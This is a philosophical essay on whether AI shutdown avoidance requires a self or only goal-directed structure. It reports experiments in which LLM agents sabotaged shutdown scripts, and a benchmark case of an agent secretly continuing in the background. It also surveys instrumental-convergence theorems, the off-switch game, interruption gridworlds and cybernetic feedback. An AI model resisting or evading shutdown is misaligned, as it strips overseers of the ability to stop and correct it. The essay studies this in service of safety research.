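# Does shutdown avoidance require a self, or only goal-directed structure?

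## What is shut down, and what a "self" could mean

Shutdown avoidance is behaviour by which an AI agent prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown. The term implies no particular cause or motive. Researchers have observed it in agents that run on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and it now figures in arguments about whether people could switch off an AI system that had begun to do harm. An animal that flees from death has a body to keep alive, and a person who does so usually has some idea of who would die. A language model has no such body and ordinarily keeps no memory from one run to the next. Some of these agents nonetheless act in ways that keep them running, and the philosophical dispute is over whether this requires a self or only goal-directed structure.

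Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a much-discussed experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. An agent works through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it receives a notice that the next use of the command will trigger a shutdown script. An agent that complies runs the command and stops there. Some agents instead interfere with the shutdown and go on answering. The three most capable of the thirteen models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) did so in 88% to 95% of runs.

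More recent models differ widely. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them in scenarios where a simulated person gives the agent a decision to make about itself. It found self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Self-preservation is broader than shutdown avoidance because it also includes resistance to replacement, restriction and retraining. Here too, the term describes only behaviour and does not imply a wish to survive.

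### How an agent runs on a stateless model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The same weights apply at every step, so generating eleven tokens takes eleven passes through them (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). Ordinary use does not change the weights.

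Only the text carries a conversation forward in this arrangement. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, its documentation for developers, describes the service as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation again with each request. The developer can also write the earlier replies instead of using Claude's. A newer option stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers between requests and deletes it five minutes after the last one, but the model still works from the text.

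An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool request, appends the result to the text and sends it all back, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before a final message ends the turn. When the text grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far.

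In the maths task, then, the shutdown notice reaches the model as one more tool result. The next pass has as its input the user's request, the problems so far and the notice, and out of it comes either compliance or interference. Whatever explains the difference must lie in the weights, as training left them, or in the text. There is no further place where a wish to go on could have built up over earlier runs. (Some agents do keep notes in files between runs, but the notes have their effect by coming back as text.)

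Researchers disagree about how much holds a single run together. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that successive passes share only the transcript and the weights, which is too little for any lasting mind to span them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each pass also draws on stored intermediate results from all the earlier tokens. By their count, predicting the 102nd token in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, involves 64,000 such links (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier positions). This is a good answer to the charge that a run is merely a series of fresh readings, but the model is no less stateless, because a server that has discarded those results can recompute them from the same text and weights.

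### The things that can end

"Shutdown" sounds like the name of one event, but at least five different things can end.

The running process is the most obvious candidate for what is shut down. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, use a strict criterion under which a process is over when it stops, even if somebody has saved its text and replays it elsewhere. The process is hard to tie to one machine. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a provider may route one step of a conversation to New York, the next to Texas and a third to California, while each server handles many other conversations. In a set-up like the Codex command-line tool, the harness runs on the user's computer and the model runs elsewhere, so switching off that computer would stop the agent but leave the servers working for everyone else.

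A conversation can continue after the process running it ends, because any server with the model's weights can resume from a saved transcript. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory, not to the hardware or the abstract model. On that view, the entity could survive even a switch to another model partway through the conversation.

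The weights are a file, and they end when no copy exists. A model series is the line of saved versions, variants and successors that a company develops, and it ends with its last member. The persona is the character that a model's replies present, such as a helpful assistant with a certain name and manner. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) describes a persona as a reusable pattern that many separate runs can share, so presumably it ends only when no model produces it any more.

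One event can end some of these and spare the rest:

| Event | Process | Conversation | Weights | Series | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off the machine that runs the agent | ends | can resume from a saved transcript | spared | spared | spared |
| Erasing the transcript of a finished run | already over | ends | spared | spared | spared |
| Deleting every copy of one version and installing its successor | ends | can pass to the successor | end | spared | survives if the successor has the same character |
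| Retraining a model into a different character | ends when the new version takes over | can pass to the new version | change, though an archive may hold the old file | spared | ends, unless the old version still runs |
| Deleting a whole series | ends | can pass to an unrelated model | end | ends | could survive in an unrelated model |

Real retirements are often milder than any of the deletions. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, citing among its reasons the shutdown-avoidant behaviour that some Claude models had shown in tests when they faced replacement. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers could still use the model afterwards and developers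 could ask for access. Retirement ended the model's standard commercial offering, but the weights, the series and the persona remained.

We need to know what the shutdown would have ended before we can ask whether an agent acted to preserve itself. In the maths task, it would have ended a process, and nothing in the notice indicated that the weights, let alone the series, were at risk.

### Five senses of "self"

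The word "self" is no more exact than "shutdown". Gallagher (2013), in *A Pattern Theory of Self*, lists eight kinds of feature that theories of the self have drawn on, including bodily, experiential, cognitive and narrative ones. Gallagher proposes that a self is a pattern of such features, none of them necessary on its own, so nobody has to choose one as the real self. This seems right for humans, in whom the features mostly occur together. But software can have some of these features without the others, so five senses of "self" need separate names.

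*A self-producing body.* *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires a genuine agent to mark itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, as a living cell does. It borrows a distinction from the philosopher Hans Jonas between the identity people assign to an artefact and the identity an organism has of its own. The paper argues that if a thing counts as an individual only because an observer draws a line around it, then something must make the observer an individual too, and this regress can end only with a system that draws its own line. A language-model agent's identity seems to be assigned, because engineers decide that a particular harness, set of weights and transcript make up one agent, and they could have drawn the boundary elsewhere.

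A *self-model* is a system's representation of itself as one cause among others in its situation. It can be very simple, with no name, character or past. An agent in the maths task would have one if it represented its own process as the thing that answers the problems, and so represented the end of that process as the end of the answers.

A *self-concept* determines what a model takes "I" to refer to, and when it takes that thing to continue or end. Hao and Ho, who use the term "self-conception", show that it affects what deleting a saved version of a model amounts to. Deletion is destruction if "I" means the weights, a reduction in numbers if it means the whole series of versions, and no loss if it means a goal that some other system goes on pursuing. An agent could have a working self-model that doesn't settle any of this. It can see that stopping will leave the problems unanswered without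 having a view on whether it is a file or a process.

*An autobiography that guides action.* Yoshizawa and Kanai reserve "functional self" for a system that treats certain memories, beliefs and commitments as its own and acts on them. Telling a story about oneself isn't enough. In their example, an agent describes itself as liking chocolate but chooses something else when offered several foods, so its self-description is only a report. On this definition, the same functional self continues if engineers move an agent's memories and commitments to a different model and these still steer its decisions. A new agent given the same persona but none of the memories only has a similar character. Restoring an agent from an old save brings back the self of that date and loses whatever came later.

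*A subject of experience.* In this sense, a system has a self only if there is something it is like to be that system. We can ask what structure explains shutdown avoidance without knowing whether the system has experience. Hao and Ho study how self-descriptions change a model's choices, whether or not the model has any capacity beyond producing text. Yoshizawa and Kanai hold that researchers can investigate functional selves without first deciding whether the systems are conscious. Experience may well matter to how people ought to treat such systems, but that is a separate question, so the discussion below leaves this sense out.

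### Three questions and five views

Whether shutdown avoidance requires a self depends on three questions: what causes the behaviour, what makes it the preservation of a self rather than the continuation of a program, and whose goal it serves. These questions roughly follow a division that Barandiaran and colleagues draw from earlier definitions of agency, in which an agent is a distinguishable entity, does something by itself, and does so according to some goal or norm. They require all three conditions before calling anything an agent. The looser engineering sense, a model in a loop with tools, leaves room for different answers to each question.

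For example, Thorstad argues that the result of the maths task is not surprising, because the experimenters had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. If so, the behaviour is caused by an instruction, the goal is the user's, and the agent preserves a process only as a means to the answers. The only self involved might be a thin self-model.

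In another case, from Zhang and colleagues, an administrator wants a research assistant running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to stop for a security update. The assistant learns from one of its tools that stopping would lead to its permanent deletion, and that nobody would be likely to notice if it kept running. It announces that it will continue in the background and never calls the shutdown tool. Because the text says the agent itself would be deleted, there is a stronger basis here for saying that it is preserving a self. But it might instead be protecting its work, or playing a character that fears deletion. The agent's own explanation wouldn't settle which, since a model's stated reasoning can differ from what drives its actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore define self-preservation by what the agent does and record its stated reason separately.

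Both agents at least appear goal-directed, in that they tend towards an outcome by varied means and despite disturbances. Five views compete over what makes a system so, and over what more, if anything, self-preservation needs:

- On the instrumental view, a goal and a model of causes are enough, because an agent that can foresee that shutdown would block its goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever the goal is.
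- The cybernetic view asks for less, a feedback loop that keeps reducing the gap between the present state and a target.
- The etiological view looks to the past and holds that behaviour has the purpose of keeping a system running only if earlier selection favoured it for having that effect.
- According to the organisational view, only a system whose parts produce and maintain one another has anything of its own to preserve.
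- The self-representation view holds that an agent preserves itself, in the full sense, only if it represents itself as the thing that would continue or end.

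## The view that a goal and a model of causes are enough

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued for the instrumental view with an imaginary robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot has no fear of death, and nobody has programmed it to protect itself. But a robot that is off plays no chess, so any action that lets people turn it off scores very badly against its goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, concluded that the robot would act strongly to prevent being turned off, and that systems with almost any other goal would too. The paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), calls self-protection a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

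Omohundro's talk adds a step between having a goal and protecting oneself. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without getting anywhere better. Omohundro expects a system that can rewrite itself to remove such flaws. A theorem of economics implies that an agent without such flaws behaves as if it gave each outcome a number and chose the action with the highest expected value. Being switched off gets a low number under nearly any goal that takes work.

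Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general thesis called instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims, including self-preservation, would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If an agent's goal lies in the future, then in many scenarios it can make success more likely by being around to act, which gives it a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom is wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and nobody would normally say that people who file tax returns to avoid trouble have a drive to do so.

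### How the argument runs on a stateless model

Omohundro and Bostrom were thinking of much more powerful systems, which might last for years. But the argument requires only four things at the moment of choice, and a language-model agent in the maths task can have all of them, even though it keeps nothing between runs.

The goal is in the transcript, as part of the user's request, so no lasting mind has to hold it. Whether a goal borrowed from a user is the model's own is a separate question. The model must also predict that shutdown would leave the remaining problems unanswered, which is easy to infer after training on human writing, in which computers that are off do no work. It must have an available action that could prevent the shutdown. Without one, the same goal and prediction would not produce shutdown avoidance, and an observer would see only compliance. Finally, nothing can outweigh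 the task. A model with a strong enough disposition to let people stop it will comply, however clearly it foresees the unanswered problems.

The transcript can also carry the agent's plan from one pass to the next. The future that matters may be very short, perhaps only the next five problems.

In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, a review of the experiments, Chin (2026) explains shutdown avoidance by a goal combined with tools and awareness of the situation, without invoking a survival instinct. Chin also notes that developers want persistence, because an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for long projects. Persistence becomes a problem when an agent treats a person's order to stop as another setback.

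### The decision as an inequality

Simple bookkeeping makes the argument easier to test. None of these authors proposed it, and it doesn't assume that a model does any such calculation. It only records which considerations would have to outweigh the others.

Let w be the weight on finishing the task. Let p₁ be the chance that the task gets finished if the agent interferes with the shutdown, and p₀ the chance if it complies. Let c be the weight on permitting the shutdown, whether from obedience, caution or respect for the user. Let s be any weight on continuing as such, apart from what continuing is good for. Interfering is then worth wp₁ + s and complying is worth wp₀ + c, so the agent interferes when

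w(p₁ − p₀) + s > c.

The task term is w(p₁ − p₀), and the self term is s. The instrumental view is that an agent can avoid shutdown when s = 0.

Suppose the notice arrives in the middle of the maths task, with w = 10 and c = 5. The problems have a 0.9 chance of getting done if the agent interferes and a 0.1 chance if it complies, because somebody might restart the job. The task term is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8, which is more than 5, so the agent interferes even though it doesn't care about its own survival. The table varies the situation but keeps w = 10 and s = 0.

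| Situation | p₁ | p₀ | Task term | c | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown in the middle of the task | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 | 5 | interferes |
| The same, with a firm instruction to permit shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 | 9 | complies |
| Another system will finish the task equally well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 5 | complies |
| A better system will take over | 0.9 | 1.0 | −1 | 5 | complies |
| Shutdown after the task is complete | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 5 | complies |

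If the shutdown comes after the last problem, the task is finished whatever the agent does, so the task term is zero. It is also zero if an equally good system will take over. If the successor is better, the goal becomes a reason to stop. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme version, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself so that the stronger can pursue the goal alone.

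When an agent interferes in the middle of a task, an observer learns only that the left side of the inequality was greater than c, not whether s is above zero. An agent with w = 10 and s = 0 reaches a total of 8 in the first row of the table, and so does an agent with w = 5 and s = 4. They behave identically, and nobody can read the separate weights off a model. When p₁ = p₀, the task term is zero whatever w is, and the condition becomes s > c. If c is zero or more, an agent that still interferes must have a positive s. Interference that harmed the task would show this too, but s would have to outweigh the harm as well as c, so an observer could miss a smaller s. The self term is isolated only when p₁ = p₀, which is why a control experiment with the shutdown placed after the task is so informative.

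Even this test is one-sided, because compliance can't rule out a self term. It shows only that s is no greater than c, the weight on obedience. The test also depends on the chances the model expects, so a promised successor makes no difference if the model doesn't believe in it. And c could be negative if, for example, the model took the notice for an attack.

A harder problem is that an agent may have goals beyond the one the experimenter gave it. The chess robot of *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) aims to win as many games as possible, and there is always another game, so p₁ never equals p₀. A model trained to be helpful in general might likewise count serving future users among its tasks. Its interference with shutdown would then look like a self term but would be a task term for work nobody had yet assigned. It also matters what is being shut down, because other processes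 can serve those users if one stops, but not if every copy of the weights is gone.

### Two theorems about how general the reason is

The chess robot shows that one goal can give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) sets out to prove that most goals do. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for agents that learn from reward. Each process has a finite set of states, and the agent moves between them by acting. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

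The paper defines "most" by grouping reward functions. Each group contains every reward function that can be made by reassigning one function's rewards among the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every group, at least as many functions count for it as against it.

If an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about its average reward over the long run, it will head for the state with the highest reward. Across all the ways of assigning four different rewards to these states, shutdown gets the highest in a quarter of them. In the other three-quarters, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. Shutdown has a reward like any other state, and the agent usually avoids it because there are three alternatives, so the argument doesn't need to assume that the agent wishes to survive.

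In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli proved a bound of three-quarters for a small example where the earlier paper had proved only one-half. They added that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the environment is finite and the policy is optimal. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent gives the distant future as much weight as the present. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they leave imperfect policies and partly hidden environments to future work. They also count every shuffle equally, although they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner has since argued that trained policies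 do not optimise reward, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the theorems to trained systems.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the result to learned goals. In Thorstad's account of their model, training determines what an agent does in situations it has met, and every goal that fits this behaviour is equally likely. In a new situation where shutdown is one of many lasting states the agent could end up in, most of those goals favour avoiding it. Thorstad finds the equal likelihoods implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake the first time they see one, and a model that has learned what theft is will generalise in the same way. It may also have learned when to honour a request to stop. I think this objection is right about today's language models, whose behaviour in new situations is far from random,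 but it doesn't show what they have learned about shutdown.

Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) starts from an agent's preferences instead of a count of goals. In Thorstad's presentation, somebody will press a shutdown button with a certain probability. The agent can leave the button alone, act to lower that probability, or act to raise it. Thornley makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
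- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It is indifferent between gambles that differ only in how they spread probability over things it is indifferent between.
- It plans by backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and working back from them.
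- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what results.

Thornley proves that an agent of this kind will reliably act to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with it pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably cause the button to be pressed. In the first case, prevention raises the chance of the outcome the agent prefers, and by the last assumption the agent is indifferent to the act of prevention itself.

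That last assumption sets c to zero in the inequality, so any positive amount on the left is enough. The theorem holds whether that amount comes from the task term or from s, so we can't use it to determine which is at work in a particular agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how to govern agents that people can interrupt, finds a trade-off in Thornley's results: patience and the ability to discriminate among options make an agent useful, but they can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

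### Agents that leave the switch alone

Both theorems treat the agent's goal as settled. But in the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot's goal is to do what a person wants, and it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows whether the act is good or bad will allow it only if it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average.

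The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, because the person's decision carries information about the goal. In the inequality, a request to stop lowers the expected worth of finishing. The advantage of waiting for the person's decision disappears if the robot is already certain that the act is good, and shrinks if the person makes mistakes. With these numbers, waiting is worth no more than acting once the person errs 40% of the time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse shutdown within a broader game of this type and require that there always be a better option than blocking a shutdown the person wants.

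Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) also studied interruption in small trained agents, as one of several safety problems tested in the simple environments of *AI Safety Gridworlds*. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the interruption test and describes its layout. The agent moves around a 7-by-8 grid in which one tile has a 50% chance of freezing it in each episode. It can press a button to disable the interruption, but the detour lengthens the route from 8 steps to 12 and cuts the reward for an uninterrupted run from 42 to 38. The safe behaviour is to ignore the button and accept the risk. But if a frozen run earns nothing, the short route averages only 21, against 38 for the detour. So an agent that maximises its average reward should press the button, even though the reward includes nothing for survival. Leike and colleagues tested two learning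 agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, and found that neither solved the set of environments satisfactorily.

An agent's incentive to avoid shutdown also depends on how it learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) identifies "off-policy" learners as good candidates for safe interruption. These learners estimate how well the best actions would do, whatever the agent did, so an interruption need not lower the estimated value of what the agent was doing when it happened.

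A later gridworld study gives a clearer counterexample to the idea that any goal leads to shutdown avoidance. Thorstad describes agents that collect coins in a limited number of steps and can press a button to make the game longer. Ordinary agents often learn to press it to get more coins. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents to have no preference between games of different lengths. These agents chose the length more or less at random, but still collected close to the most coins possible in the time they had. A goal and a grasp of causes are therefore enough only if the goal makes a longer run better than a shorter one. Thorstad considers it a drawback that the trained agents give up coins they could have had, but those extra coins are the reason ordinary agents press the button.

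### Agents with many goals, and goals drawn at random

Most agents have more than one goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent reach its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue it, which Bostrom's thesis conflates. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Likewise, self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Without assumptions about all the agent's goals and their weights, we can't infer that it will avoid shutdown.

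Thorstad makes a related point against Thornley, using the example of a dog that picks up something unpleasant on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it, but prefers to drop it when told to. A shutdown request can change an agent's choice in a similar way. The request is evidence that continuing may do harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it has defied them. Such an agent does not satisfy Thornley's last assumption once somebody has asked it to stop.

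According to Thorstad, Thornley replies that it would be difficult to train agents to dislike manipulating the button. Thorstad answers that this difficulty matters only if the agents are otherwise disposed to resist requests and cause a catastrophe, which is what the argument was supposed to show. This is a good objection to a prediction about all advanced agents, and Thorstad is criticizing the use of such predictions to argue for existential risk. The objection is much weaker against the instrumental explanation of the maths task, because on Thorstad's own account of that result, it is quite plausible that the task term was large and c was small.

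Thorstad also attacks the counting in Turner's theorem by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. We could accept this, in which case building a Dreamland would solve the shutdown problem. Or we could object that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them about equally. But then we can no longer trust the method of counting states, which is what made shutdown look unattractive.

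Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis under its own assumption that we know nothing about an agent's desires. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off decision between any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one would preserve its life and the other would end it. But Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires in many simple decisions, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

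This last bias resembles Turner's result, but it can favor risking death. Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize has only a one-in-five chance of being the one Sia wants most, so Sia will probably wait. Now suppose Sia must choose between a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Sia is more likely to play roulette, because roulette can lead to more choices. Turner's theorem concerns decisions in which staying alive does keep options open, because shutdown is a state with nothing after it.

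Thorstad also cites a critique by Nathaniel Sharadin (2025), *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, which depends on what it means for an act to promote a goal. The inequality assumes that an act promotes a goal by making it more likely. Other accounts might change the task term in difficult cases, but the maths task is not a difficult case, because interfering leads to more answers and complying leads to none.

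The best reply to Gallow is that a language model's goal in a particular run comes largely from a request, so it isn't a random draw. People ask for things like answers and working code, which an agent has to be running to produce. In the middle of such a task, p₁ will usually be greater than p₀. This defence gives up the claim that rationality alone leads to self-preservation, and relies instead on facts about the task and the agent's other goals. That is enough to explain behaviour in an experiment, but we have to check those facts each time.

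### Whether the causal model must contain a self

To estimate p₁ and p₀, a model must connect its possible actions with the shutdown, and the shutdown with the task. *Human Control* (2023) presents this structure as a causal diagram. An early decision by the AI influences a person, who influences the AI's later decision about whether to obey. That decision affects whether the AI shuts down, which affects how well things go for the person. Whether the AI is on or off is one variable in this chain, and the mathematics does not require the AI to think of it as "my" state.

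Suppose a model doing the maths task represents that a process is answering the problems, that the next command will end that process, and that the remaining problems will then go unanswered. This is enough to make p₁ greater than p₀. Adding "and that process is me" changes neither number. The model doesn't need to work out which actions are its own, because the harness carries out whatever tool request the model produces. A night watchman reasons in much the same way when he stops a cleaner from unplugging a computer during a long calculation, even though he is not the computer.

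A self-model can still be useful. If a notice announces the end of a deployment identified only by a number, the model has to connect that number with the process answering the problems before it can infer that the shutdown threatens that work. The simplest way is to represent which deployment it is running on. But this is a very minimal self-model, and it doesn't require a self-concept. Omohundro expects advanced systems to model themselves carefully, but mainly because he expects them to try to improve their own code without damaging their goals.

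Some agents could avoid shutdown with even less than a goal and a model of causes. According to *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent that learns by trial and error need not be aware of an off button. It may discover only that certain actions make its trials last longer and bring more reward. A stateless model that reads a shutdown notice once cannot learn this way within the run, so it must either predict the effect of its action or rely on a habit from training. A model that predicts the effect should behave differently when another system will finish the task, whereas one that relies on a habit of clearing obstacles might not.

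Bostrom's own account makes the self even less important. Software can be copied and moved, so an agent may have little instrumental reason to preserve a particular implementation, and Bostrom suggests that continuity of goals might be a key part of survival for such agents. If somebody will resume a saved conversation tomorrow, stopping the process today only delays the task. On the instrumental view, an agent should also protect another process doing its task as readily as it protects its own, and let its own process end once the task no longer depends on it. If an agent consistently favoured its own process when the task gave it no reason to, a goal and a model of causes would not be enough to explain its behaviour.

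## The cybernetic view: purpose as feedback

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C by turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It does not weigh options or foresee anything. On the cybernetic view, purpose is this kind of correction, so a system could act to stay on without working out that shutdown would defeat its goal.

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces its founding essay to wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), classified behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, leaving aside what happens inside.

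### Correcting the distance from a goal

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Many machines don't behave purposefully in this sense. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement isn't directed to any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it can equally well be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo does behave purposefully, because reaching the ship is part of how it works.

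The torpedo steers by negative feedback. At each moment, the gap between its course and the ship determines how it turns, and turning reduces the gap. In positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, part of a machine's output adds to its input, which doesn't correct errors. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that the remaining error controls. This removes the old worry that a purpose requires a future event to cause a present one, because the torpedo turns in response to the present gap rather than the future hit.

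Feedback can also go wrong. A machine tracking a moving light may overshoot and then overcorrect, so that each swing is wider than the last and it misses the light. Similarly, patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, have hands that are steady at rest but swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. This similarity led Rosenblueth and colleagues to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control this sort of feedback.

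"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also distinguishes feedback loops that predict from those that don't. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. This distinction matters for shutdown because a loop that corrects only past errors can't correct being switched off, since by then it has stopped running. To keep itself running, a system has to respond to something that changes before shutdown, such as a falling battery charge or a written notice.

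### The homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) put survival at the centre of the theory by defining behaviour as adaptive if it keeps an organism's essential variables within the limits that life requires. Blood glucose, for example, should stay between about 0.06% and 0.18%. When it drops below about 0.07%, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. Hunger also increases. The correction therefore starts slightly before glucose becomes dangerously low.

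The body has these mechanisms from birth, and Ashby wanted to explain how an animal acquires new ones. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may stalk it, dab at it or walk almost into it. An experienced cat sits at a comfortable distance and moves back if the fire burns more fiercely. Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to show how such a change could come about without a teacher. It works as follows:

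1. Each of four units carries a magnet that can swing to either side of a central position. The further the magnet swings, the larger the current its unit sends to the other three.
2. Those currents push the other magnets, which changes the currents that they send back.
3. Settings in each unit fix the direction and strength of the pushes. With some settings, the magnets settle in the centre and return there after a nudge. With others, each movement provokes a larger one and the magnets run away.
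4. If a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a switch in its unit moves on a step and replaces some of the settings with values that Ashby took from a table of random numbers.
5. If the magnet stays beyond the limit, the switch steps again. Once the magnet comes back, the switch stops and the settings remain.

The four switches have 25 positions each, which gives 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. The machine stores no information about which of them are stable. It keeps a stable combination only because that combination no longer triggers the switches. Ashby calls such a system ultrastable. Di Paolo (2006) describes the design as a double feedback, in which one loop connects the system to its surroundings and a second lets the essential variables change the first loop's settings.

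In one demonstration, Ashby ran a single unit that fed back into itself and then reversed a connection. The magnet ran away and crossed the limit, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. After a second reversal, three settings failed before a fourth worked. An ordinary automatic pilot can't recover in this way. If somebody connects it backwards, it will respond to a small roll by rolling the plane further, and will go on doing so to the very end. A homeostat in its place would make the same mistake only until the roll became large enough to change the settings. (It would still need to find a good setting before the plane hit the ground.)

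### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers later looked for signs of goal-directedness that would apply to any mechanism. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) draws two from the work of Gerd Sommerhoff, Ernest Nagel and others. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course. A falcon shows plasticity by heading for its prey from wherever it is in a field, and persistence by changing its flight when the prey moves.

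On this definition, a disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. In the maths task, the shutdown notice is a disturbance to the outcome of answering all the problems. Whether it is a disturbance to any other outcome depends on what else the agent is directed to.

The designer's intentions do not determine how a system is organised. Tugby notes that a system could have the right organisation by accident, and cites a remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener that a weapon might turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, whatever its designer wanted. Similarly, a developer who meant to build an agent that answers questions could have built one that also corrects for threats to its own operation, and we have to disturb the agent to find out.

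### Two places for survival in a loop

A thermostat needs electricity to regulate the temperature, but it does nothing to protect its supply, even when somebody reaches for the plug. It regulates the temperature and not its own running. A torpedo also has to run to achieve its goal, but it stops running when it succeeds, because it explodes on reaching the ship.

In a living body, survival is much closer to being the thing regulated. Conant and Ashby describe the brain as a complex regulator for its owner's survival. In *Teleology*, Tugby sets out Christopher Boorse's view that survival and reproduction are an organism's "apical" goals, which all its working parts serve. But the body measures things survival depends on, such as glucose and temperature, rather than survival itself. A machine could do the same with its battery charge without having any idea of itself.

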